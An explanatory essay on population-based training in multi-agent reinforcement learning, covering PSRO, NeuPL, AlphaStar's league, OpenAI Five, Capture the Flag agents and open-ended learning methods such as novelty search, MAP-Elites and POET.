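If cycles become rarer as players improve, as in the spinning-top picture of games, strong players should need smaller populations. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* analyses this for an idealised game whose policies fall into layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. A learner that keeps only its latest policy can circle within one layer forever. If it keeps every policy in the layer and accepts a new one only when it beats them all, the new policy must come from a higher layer.

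The paper proves that this procedure reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the largest layer it still has to get through. That number may be small for strong policies but can be impractically large for weak ones. The paper shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, using hypothetical players who signal identity numbers with their opening moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged list. People don't play like this, but a learner that starts from random play might move from one similarly pointless policy to another. Starting by imitating human games avoids many of these policies.

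To test this picture, the researchers built about 1,000 players for each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. They varied the players' search depth and random seed, and included players that tried to lose. They then found an equilibrium, removed the players it used as one group, and repeated this with the rest. In the nine real games they studied, the groups were largest at middling strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest play. Colonel Blotto did not show this pattern, because stronger play there requires mixing more and more policies. In a simple learning experiment, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost all cases.

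The evidence supports using a population early in training, but it doesn't show that a strong agent can safely do without one. The sampled players mostly came from standard search programs, which may all miss the same strategies. KataGo is superhuman but still belongs to a cycle with an amateur-level adversary. Calculating the critical size in a large game is also impractical because it would require searching the whole game.

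### Where population-based training fits in

Population-based training (PBT), the method of Jaderberg and colleagues, adjusts the settings each learner trains with, such as its learning rate. Weaker learners copy the weights and settings of stronger ones, then alter the settings. PBT compares learners on the result that matters, such as their score in the game, even if they train on something else. Since training continues from the copied weights, the settings can change over the course of a run. A learner might start with a high learning rate and end with a low one.

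Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners that each try to reduce two numbers from 0.9 to 0. One learner's settings let it shrink only the first number, and the other's let it shrink only the second, so each learner working alone leaves one number at 0.9. If one learner can copy the other's numbers and continue with different settings, both numbers can shrink.

The method can also tune the learners in PSRO or another form of population play, but then an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the population. In a population where two agents play rock, one plays paper and one plays scissors, paper has the best average score because it beats both rocks, and scissors has the worst. If the scissors agent copies the paper agent, the population loses the only agent that could beat paper. Combining the two methods therefore requires some way to protect useful opponents,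 such as storing old policies where the copying step can't overwrite them.

### One network for the whole population

Standard PSRO trains each policy separately, often from scratch. In a football game, every new policy would have to learn to run before it could learn to defend. It's also hard to know when to stop training, because a policy that has stopped improving may have found a best response or may only be stuck temporarily. If the designer stops too early, a half-trained policy joins the population permanently.

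*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by storing the whole population in one neural network. The network receives an extra input that lists how often the current policy should play against each of the others. Changing this list makes the network act as a different policy. The policies share skills such as movement, and they all keep training together, so an early one can still improve after later ones have appeared.

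"NeuPL: Neural Population Learning" tested its method in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players collect items on a map and see only a small area in front of them. The first three policies learned to collect mostly rock, paper or scissors. A fourth learned to watch its opponent and respond, and a fifth learned to deceive the fourth. A NeuPL population of eight policies beat populations of eight from standard PSRO, even when PSRO had used twice as many training updates.

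Shared skills seem to explain much of this. When Liu and colleagues trained a fresh network against a mixture of four or seven of the finished policies, it failed to find a winning response even after long training. Networks that started with the perception and memory parts of the trained NeuPL network succeeded. So a learner may fail to find a better response because it lacks the skill, not because none exists. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) extends the method so that the network can respond to any mixture of the population's policies, not only the mixtures on its training lists.

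### What the guarantees cover

PSRO reaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game if its best responses are exact and step 2 solves for an equilibrium. NeuPL has a similar guarantee under further conditions, including a large enough population. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the stopping rule in the rock-paper-scissors example no longer proves that training has reached an equilibrium. For example, KataGo's developers could have trained for a long time without finding a policy that captures its large rings, even though one existed.

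Even with perfect best responses, a poor choice of mixture can waste most of the training. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study rules that choose the mixture using only the payoff table of existing policies. They prove that for any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. With a rule based on knowledge of the full game, PSRO could sometimes finish in a few rounds.

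Their own algorithm, Global PSRO, trains several candidates against different mixtures and estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one. It keeps the candidate that lowers this number the most, together with the best response found during the check. Population exploitability here means the exploitability of the best mixture that the population allows. In Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards and about 154 million steps of training, the best version of each method reached these estimates:

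| Method | Population exploitability |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.178 |
| PSRO with a reward for differing from existing policies | 0.149 |
| NeuPL | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |

The reward for being different helped little, if at all, given the variation between runs. Choosing candidates at random instead of by their estimated effect on the population removed much of Global PSRO's advantage in smaller games. A new policy therefore seems to reduce exploitation more by filling a gap than by being unusual. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO.

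Another recent improvement changes how new policies are weighted. Some versions of double oracle update the mixture a little after every round and reset to equal weights whenever a policy joins. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead calculates how the new policy would have scored against the opponent's average play so far, and gives it the weight that score would have produced. If two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, it gets half of the play and the others keep their ratio of two to one. With k policies after T rounds, this lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the distance from equilibrium from about √(k ln k / T) to √(k / T), which is roughly a factor of two for 100 policies, ignoring constants. The proof assumes exact payoffs and a limit on how much new policies disrupt the mixture, and it covers only opponents already in the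 population.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information, and compared learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods derived from fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform generic ones such as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that stores no population. Many earlier papers had assumed that simple self-play fails in such games. The result weakens the case for maintaining a population if the only goal is a policy that is hard to exploit. However, exploitability doesn't measure how much an agent can gain from a weak opponent or how well it works with a partner.

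With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects an agent if the others change theirs. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If everyone chooses at random, they are at an equilibrium and average 0. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, loses 2 points half the time and averages −1. The payoff table also becomes unmanageable as players are added. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five.

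*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's standard guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, and replaces the equilibrium solver with α-Rank, which ranks policies by how they would fare in an idealised evolutionary process. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria, in which each player gets an instruction from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. This gives PSRO a sensible target in games with many players and mixed motives, but strangers may not have a shared signal.

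In a cooperative game, PSRO can meet its stopping rule without learning anything about strangers. Suppose the population for the game of ten identical doors starts with one policy, which always picks the third door. The solution is to pick the third door, and the best response is to pick it too. This earns 1 point, the highest possible score, so no policy can improve on it and the algorithm stops. The agent still matches a stranger only one time in ten. A policy that always picks the seventh door would score 0 with the existing one, so an algorithm that adds only best responses would not add it.

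## What did populations achieve in large competitive games?

In 2018 and 2019, three projects trained agents to play video games that are far too large for computing exact best responses or complete payoff tables. DeepMind trained populations for Capture the Flag and StarCraft II, while OpenAI relied mostly on self-play for Dota 2. All three projects produced agents that beat strong human players, so comparing them gives some idea of what a population adds.

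### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each guard a flag and try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A tagged player is sent back to their own base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a two-against-two version built from Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and the points they scored. The map changed from game to game, so they could not memorise a layout.

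Thirty agents trained together. For each game, the system picked one agent at random, added three others of similar strength and split the four into teams at random, so agents played both with and against one another. An agent that the first would beat 75% of the time was about a third as likely to be picked as one of equal strength, and an agent that it would beat 90% of the time was about 6% as likely.

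A game lasts 4,500 steps, so the final result gives an agent little information about which of its actions mattered. Agents that trained by self-play with only this result as a reward learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent in the population its own internal rewards, a table of 13 numbers for events such as picking up a flag or getting tagged. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to collect as much internal reward as possible, while population-based training (PBT) adjusted the rewards themselves and the usual learning settings. PBT selected agents by their chance of winning, so a reward table spread to other agents only if it led to wins. The agents' rewards for picking up the flag were large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

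Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of game time. The researchers then held a tournament with 40 people who had played similar games. It mixed humans and agents at random as teammates and opponents on new maps, and nobody told the humans which players were agents. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of humans. No pair of humans beat a pair of agents, and teams of one human and one agent beat them about 5% of the time. In a survey, the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

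This is some evidence that population training prepares agents for unfamiliar partners. But a very strong player can be a welcome teammate without adapting to its partners. The human tournament also did not include agents trained by self-play, which might have done well with human partners too.

The agents also reacted faster than people. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of the time against them.

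Training in a population contributed to this success, but two other changes to the agent added more. The researchers tested several versions of the agent in a game without opponents, where two copies of the same agent fetch flags. An agent trained by self-play with Quake's standard points as rewards fetched 9 flags per match, and one trained in a population with the same rewards fetched 14. Adding learned internal rewards raised this to 23, and adding a network that works on a fast and a slow timescale raised it to 37. The increase from 9 to 14 is hard to interpret, because PBT tuned the learning settings of the population but not those of the self-play agent.

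The agents were also predictable. Two professional game testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had mapped the agents' usual routes and coordinated to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and scout for an enemy they can only partly see. Each player controls one of three races with different units. The game's strategies form many cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

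Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this with a "league" of twelve learning agents, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. By the end, the league had created almost 900 players. The agents had three different roles:

| Role | Number | Training opponents | After adding a copy |
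|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past players that are a particular problem (15%) | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or often their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of games | Starts again from imitation of humans |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Starts again 25% of the time |

Main agents learn to beat everyone. Main exploiters only look for weaknesses in the current main agents, which then have to fix them. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing their flaws. An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player, so it can specialise in a single trick.

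Playing all past opponents equally often would waste many games on opponents that no longer pose a challenge. Prioritised fictitious self-play solves this by choosing opponents according to the learner's results against them. If x(B) is learner A's estimated chance of beating opponent B, the probability of choosing B is

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A usually loses to. A larger p strengthens this preference, and an opponent that A always beats never comes up. The alternative f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about A's own strength, which helps a learner that would otherwise lose nearly every game. With three possible opponents, the rules give these probabilities:

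| A's chance of winning | Equal choice | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, with limits on how fast it could act. It won 61 of 90 games in its final evaluation, and its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races.

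### The league or the human games?

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for departing from the imitated policy. The main agents also received rewards for following openings and unit choices sampled from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions in smaller experiments with one map, one race and less training. Their ratings use a scale on which a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" program scores 603. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above:

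| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from imitated play | 1,400 |
| Human openings and unit choices to follow | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

Human data added almost 1,400 points to AlphaStar's score, while the exploiters added 284. Without human data, the agent did worse than the game's "very easy" program, which scores 418. DeepMind concluded that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but human data was AlphaStar's most important ingredient, and the usual description of AlphaStar as a triumph of league training omits it.

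The two contributions also overlap, because some of the league's diversity came from people. Human openings gave the main agents different strategies to play, which made them more varied opponents for one another.

The exploiters had a larger effect on the league as a whole than on its main agents. Relative population performance, which compares two populations when each plays its best mixture, was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both main and league exploiters. The 284-point gain in the main agents' rating may somewhat overstate the exploiters' benefit. The opponents used for these ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had practised against exploiters may have had an advantage.

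Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters. The last column shows the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
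| Half latest, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by self-play alone forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Adding practice against past versions greatly reduced this forgetting but made the agent only slightly stronger overall.

To test robustness against new opponents, the researchers separately trained 17 agents, each with a particular human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. This is good evidence that the league prepared agents for opponents outside it, although the 17 agents came from the same training method and human data.

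There is less evidence about how these systems fare against humans who look for weaknesses. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, but a prototype with a restricted view of the map then lost a game to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. He said he could still spot some weaknesses in the later Grandmaster version. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know they were playing it, so they could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

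### OpenAI Five's single lineage

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a single network and used a copy of it to control each hero on a team. The network did not learn from human games, but the researchers designed its rewards by hand and scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy.

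OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, to prevent forgetting. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and versions with higher scores were more likely to be chosen as opponents. As in prioritised fictitious self-play, old versions that had become easy to beat were chosen less and less often.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the main annual Dota 2 tournament. In April 2019, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributes this success mainly to eight times more training compute.

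OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play began, and without those the win rate is 99.0%. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that players had catalogued OpenAI Five's weaknesses but found no exploits that were easy to carry out.

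Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games. ONE Esports says the team won these ten in a row, all by split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack along several paths at once instead of fighting as a group. Other teams rarely won twice in a row, so the weakness was probably hard to exploit. But four days of human play is a milder test than KataGo faced from adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

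OpenAI Five could also play alongside humans, although all its teammates in training had been copies of itself. OpenAI was surprised that this required no special training, but called the ability rudimentary. People played 35,466 cooperative games with the agent over the four days. Earlier testers said they felt supported by it, though their impressions don't measure how much it helped. This fits poorly with the failures of self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi. Perhaps a strong Dota player can contribute without sharing many conventions with its teammates.

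### Was a diverse population unnecessary?

OpenAI Five beat the world champions of Dota 2 without separate exploiters or a population of differently trained agents. This does not show that variety is unnecessary, because its training was varied in other ways. It played one in five training games against a past version of itself. The training system picked teams at random from 17 heroes, which allows 6,188 different teams of five, and varied the heroes' starting strength, money and items. Berner and colleagues considered such variety necessary for handling the many strategies that humans use. They did not train a league for comparison, and the full game has 117 heroes, which may allow more strategies that a single lineage would miss.

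The amount of compute used is a better argument for the simpler method. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days (each is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second), or about 7 × 10^22 operations. Some of that compute went to adapting the agent as the game and the code changed. A second agent, trained from scratch on the final game and code, used 150 petaflop/s-days and won more than 98% of games against the first.

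Vinyals and colleagues report that each of AlphaStar's twelve agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips for 44 days. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a LessWrong discussion, alexlyzhov (2021) estimates a total of about 2 × 10^23 operations, assuming that the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. That is roughly three times the total for OpenAI Five and fifteen times the total for OpenAI Five's successor. The games differ too much to attribute the whole difference to training a league, but only three of AlphaStar's twelve agents were main agents, and the other nine were trained to provide opponents.

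### What later projects kept

Recent projects have mostly kept past versions of their agents as opponents, while full leagues are less common. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends prioritised fictitious self-play because equal sampling makes agents waste time on opponents that are too weak or too strong. AlphaStar's designers used it for the same reason.

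*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small league that needs little compute. An agent races against its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise against one of 20 fixed policies. Four of these learned to set fast lap times while ignoring other racers, which makes them aggressive and prone to taking risks. The rest come from other training runs. According to the paper, an agent's past versions have similar strategies, so self-play alone would leave out some of the situations that arise in a race.

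The benefit of a league is hard to isolate, as a comparison in the fighting game Street Fighter shows. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training earned the highest rating of five methods, ahead of PSRO and two methods without a population. But the league trained for about 640 million steps per side, while PSRO trained for about 250 million, so some of the league's advantage may have come from longer training.

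Self-play also continues to produce very strong agents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that won 82.5% of its 1,147 ranked games of Generals.io, an online strategy game. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67. Because these opponents could play the agent repeatedly, the results test robustness better than AlphaStar's anonymous matches did.

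Self-play does not always lead to forgetting. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) tested final policies against versions saved throughout training, and the final policies won or drew more than half of their games against every saved version. In a boxing game, the final policy won over 80% of games against every earlier version. These results fit the doubts that Rudolph and colleagues raised about the need for population methods. Whether a population is worth using seems to depend on how strongly a game's strategies form cycles and how much variety the game already provides.

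### Robust within one game

Together, these projects support the claim that practice against past versions and exploiters makes an agent more robust in the game it trained on. None of them shows competence across games, and even small changes to a game could require more training. AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race. When the game's publisher changed the set of maps shortly before AlphaStar's final test, the researchers used only the four maps that remained from the old set instead of retraining the agent. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent's play with the new heroes did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG.

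The Capture the Flag agents generalised furthest. They could play on new maps and in teams of one to four, although they had trained only in pairs. Their training used random maps from the beginning, so this flexibility probably came as much from the changing environment as from the population. But the rules and the goal stayed the same, so training did not reward skills useful only in other games. DeepMind's later XLand project varied the games as well.

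## What is open-ended learning, and why expect general competence from it?

The agents that mastered StarCraft II and Dota 2 each learned a single game. Open-ended learning aims to remove this limit with a training process that has no final goal and keeps generating new tasks as the agents improve. Its supporters hope that agents trained this way will also cope with challenges that nobody planned for, including unfamiliar co-players.

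### Rewarding novelty

The idea of open-ended learning comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the creativity of evolution on a computer. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for resources on a virtual computer. Parasites evolved, followed by programs immune to them. In PolyWorld, simulated creatures had no goal except survival, and some began to flock and forage. But innovation in such worlds eventually slowed down, as Lehman and Stanley (2011) recount in *Abandoning Objectives*.

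Most researchers concluded that they needed more lifelike worlds. Lehman and Stanley instead proposed rewarding novelty directly, a method they had introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They argue that rewarding progress towards a goal often leads a learner into a dead end. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, a person has to push their fingers together, even though the goal is to get them apart.

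Novelty search ignores the goal. The researcher decides how to describe a behaviour, for example by the place where a robot ends up, and the algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. A new behaviour x gets the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ in the archive and the current population. If k is 3 and the neighbours are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the score is 4. The algorithm then creates new robots by altering those with the highest scores.

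Lehman and Stanley tested this in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for finishing near the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for random selection and 39 for novelty search. Novelty search did much worse when they removed two of the maze's outer walls, because a robot could then reach a new place just by wandering off in a slightly different direction. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-based search. Novelty seems to be a good guide only where doing something new requires learning something useful.

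### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search puts no pressure on a robot to do anything well. Quality-diversity algorithms add this pressure by looking for many kinds of solution and keeping the best of each. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple one called MAP-Elites. To design a variety of fast robots, it works like this:

1. The user picks a measure of performance, here speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid with one cell for every combination.
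2. The algorithm generates random designs, tests them and puts each into the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the fastest.
3. It picks a design from the grid at random and makes a slightly altered copy.
4. It tests the copy and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy moves in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
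5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

If an altered copy of the best short robot turns out to be tall, and is faster than the best tall robot so far, it replaces that robot. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls this goal switching and compares it to the invention of the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than attempts to build a faster oven.

Researchers have since used quality-diversity methods to build varied partners for Overcooked. But MAP-Elites produces variety only in the features the user chose, and the task never changes.

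### Inventing the tasks

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, changes the task as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that walks through obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the width of its gaps, the height of its tree stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then repeats three steps:

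1. **Create new courses.** When an agent scores at least 200 points on its course, which usually means that it can reach the end, POET may copy the course and alter it at random. It rejects a new course as too hard if the agent scores below 50 on it, and as too easy if the agent scores above 300. Among the rest, it prefers those least like the courses it has already seen.
2. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
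3. **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries out agents from other courses on each course. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

POET keeps at most 20 courses active and drops the oldest to make room.

In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent and scored 349 after more training. The crouching agent scored only 309 with the same amount of training, and it never learned to stand when the researchers trained it alone.

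Wang and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on five of POET's difficult courses. None scored above 40, while POET's agents all passed 230, the threshold for solving a course. This comparison favours POET, because it uses only courses that POET had already solved. In a fairer test, they did three complete runs of POET without transfers. None of these solved a course in the hardest category, while all three normal runs did.

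However, POET's agents never interact with each other. They form a population only in that one can replace another, so POET's success is evidence that training in varied environments helps, but not that training with varied co-players does.

Clune sees POET as a first step towards "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn everything needed to produce general AI. Such an algorithm would have to discover the neural network's design, how it learns, and the environments it learns in. He considers the environments the hardest and least studied part. He thinks the approach can work mainly because evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind.

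### When is a process open-ended?

Researchers long used "open-ended" without an agreed definition, and *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) described formalising the idea as the field's grand challenge. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system is open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

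Suppose an observer has seen the system's first t outputs and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the average error of that prediction. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an even later output T′ with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict is still to come. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

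ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Seeing more of the past always makes a given future output easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails this test because the observer soon learns how the static behaves on average, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails for the opposite reason, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next. Self-play that cycles through rock, paper and scissors is also not open-ended, since an observer who has spotted the cycle can predict every later policy.

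Hughes and colleagues judge DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo to be open-ended. Its outputs are the successive policies it produces during training. These played moves that surprised experts, and people who studied the moves got better at playing against it, but later policies still beat them. Yet AlphaGo can only play Go. KataGo, which learned in a similar way, would presumably also count as open-ended, despite its weakness against ring attacks. A system can therefore be open-ended without being general or robust.

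### Why learn among other learners?

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

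Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, develop the idea further. Taken together, the two papers support an argument with four premises:

1. A learner becomes only as capable as its tasks require, and people cannot design enough tasks by hand.
2. When agents learn together, each one's progress changes the task that the others face. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum.
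3. These challenges can keep getting harder instead of stopping or repeating.
4. Life among other agents rewards general abilities, such as predicting, persuading and learning from others.

If all four hold, a population of agents that learn together could become generally intelligent without anyone designing the tasks.

The fourth premise draws on the "social brain" hypothesis from biology, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report. An animal that returns favours can gain from lasting relationships, but cheats can exploit this. Animals then benefit from detecting cheats, and cheats benefit from avoiding detection, so each improvement in one animal's social skills raises the demands on the rest.

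Experiments such as hide-and-seek and XLand test parts of this argument, but its premises are also open to dispute on general grounds.

Language models are a problem for the first premise, because they acquired broad abilities from human writing without anyone designing a task for each ability. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues respond that this writing is a product of social life, and that any fixed collection of data has limits. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the experiment's result.

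### Can the challenges keep coming?

The third premise is the most doubtful. Lehman and Stanley list three ways simulated arms races had failed by 2011. The competitors settled into mediocre play, cycled through the same strategies, or became so unequal in skill that the weaker side had nothing to learn from losing. Leibo and colleagues accept that an autocurriculum can repeat the same challenges forever. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that if two-player zero-sum games are shaped like a spinning top, with the range of strategies narrowing at high skill, agents encounter less that is new as they improve.

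Leibo and colleagues answer that successful methods train against a large and varied set of past policies, and that humans' unusually long cultural memory serves the same purpose. Such a memory guards against forgetting, as it did for KataGo, but it doesn't supply new challenges.

Leibo and colleagues have a better answer for groups with mixed motives, where solving one problem often creates another. Suppose a village agrees to fine anyone who takes too many fish. Someone then has to watch the boats, and each villager would rather someone else did it. If the village hires a guard, it needs a way to keep the guard honest. Such a series of problems could grow more complex without repeating itself. In artificial agents, Leibo and colleagues could point only to "hints" of this, such as an experiment in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource.

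In purely cooperative games, agents may never start to challenge each other, because two agents that have settled on the same door have nothing new to learn from each other. The argument from autocurricula is therefore weakest for cooperation with strangers.

A fixed environment also limits what co-learners can teach one another. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an intelligence that writes poetry or invents mathematics. Simple rules can support a very deep skill, as they do in Go, but that skill isn't necessarily broad. POET has the same problem, since its agents can meet only the obstacles on its list. According to Hughes and colleagues, even AdA, an agent trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants, stopped doing much that was new after about a month.

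Clune proposes using a neural network to generate environments, which could in theory produce any task, including the opponents in it. He admits that the space of possible environments might then be too large to search, and that nobody knows what to reward the generator for. He tentatively suggests favouring environments that are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which agents with experience of earlier environments learn faster than beginners. The second condition is meant to exclude tasks that are new but pointless, like reaching places outside the walls of Lehman and Stanley's maze.

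What counts as new also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. It is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can learn nothing from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds nothing new in them. They argue that human observers matter most, because the purpose is to produce things that people value. They suggest using language models, which have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, to choose which discoveries to pursue. This is practical, but it gives up part of the original promise that the process would generate its own direction, because human data now steers it.

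### Does social life favour intelligence?

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the biological argument. Many animals live in groups and compete with one another, but only humans have built up technology over thousands of generations, so social competition can't be enough on its own.

Cooperation can even reduce the intelligence of individuals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that insects in highly cooperative colonies form specialised castes with smaller brains, and that brain size also declines among social mammals as group members become more closely related. A group that divides its work well may not need clever members. Copying others can also hold back progress. If copying is much easier than inventing, fewer individuals invent, and soon there is less worth copying.

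Both papers attribute the human exception to culture, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues particularly emphasise language, which lets people pass on what they learn and reorganise their groups quickly. This is plausible, but it shifts much of the explanation from learning alongside others to language and culture, which populations of game-playing agents mostly lack. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that current multi-agent methods do not produce innovations that keep building on one another, and that each mechanism they discuss has had only partial success. They expect a system that combines all of them to do better, but this is still only a research proposal.

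### Evolution's budget

Evolution is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence, but not how often one does, because nobody would be here to ask if it had failed on Earth. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years, while one POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or seven years on a single core, and its agents learned only to walk over obstacles in two dimensions.

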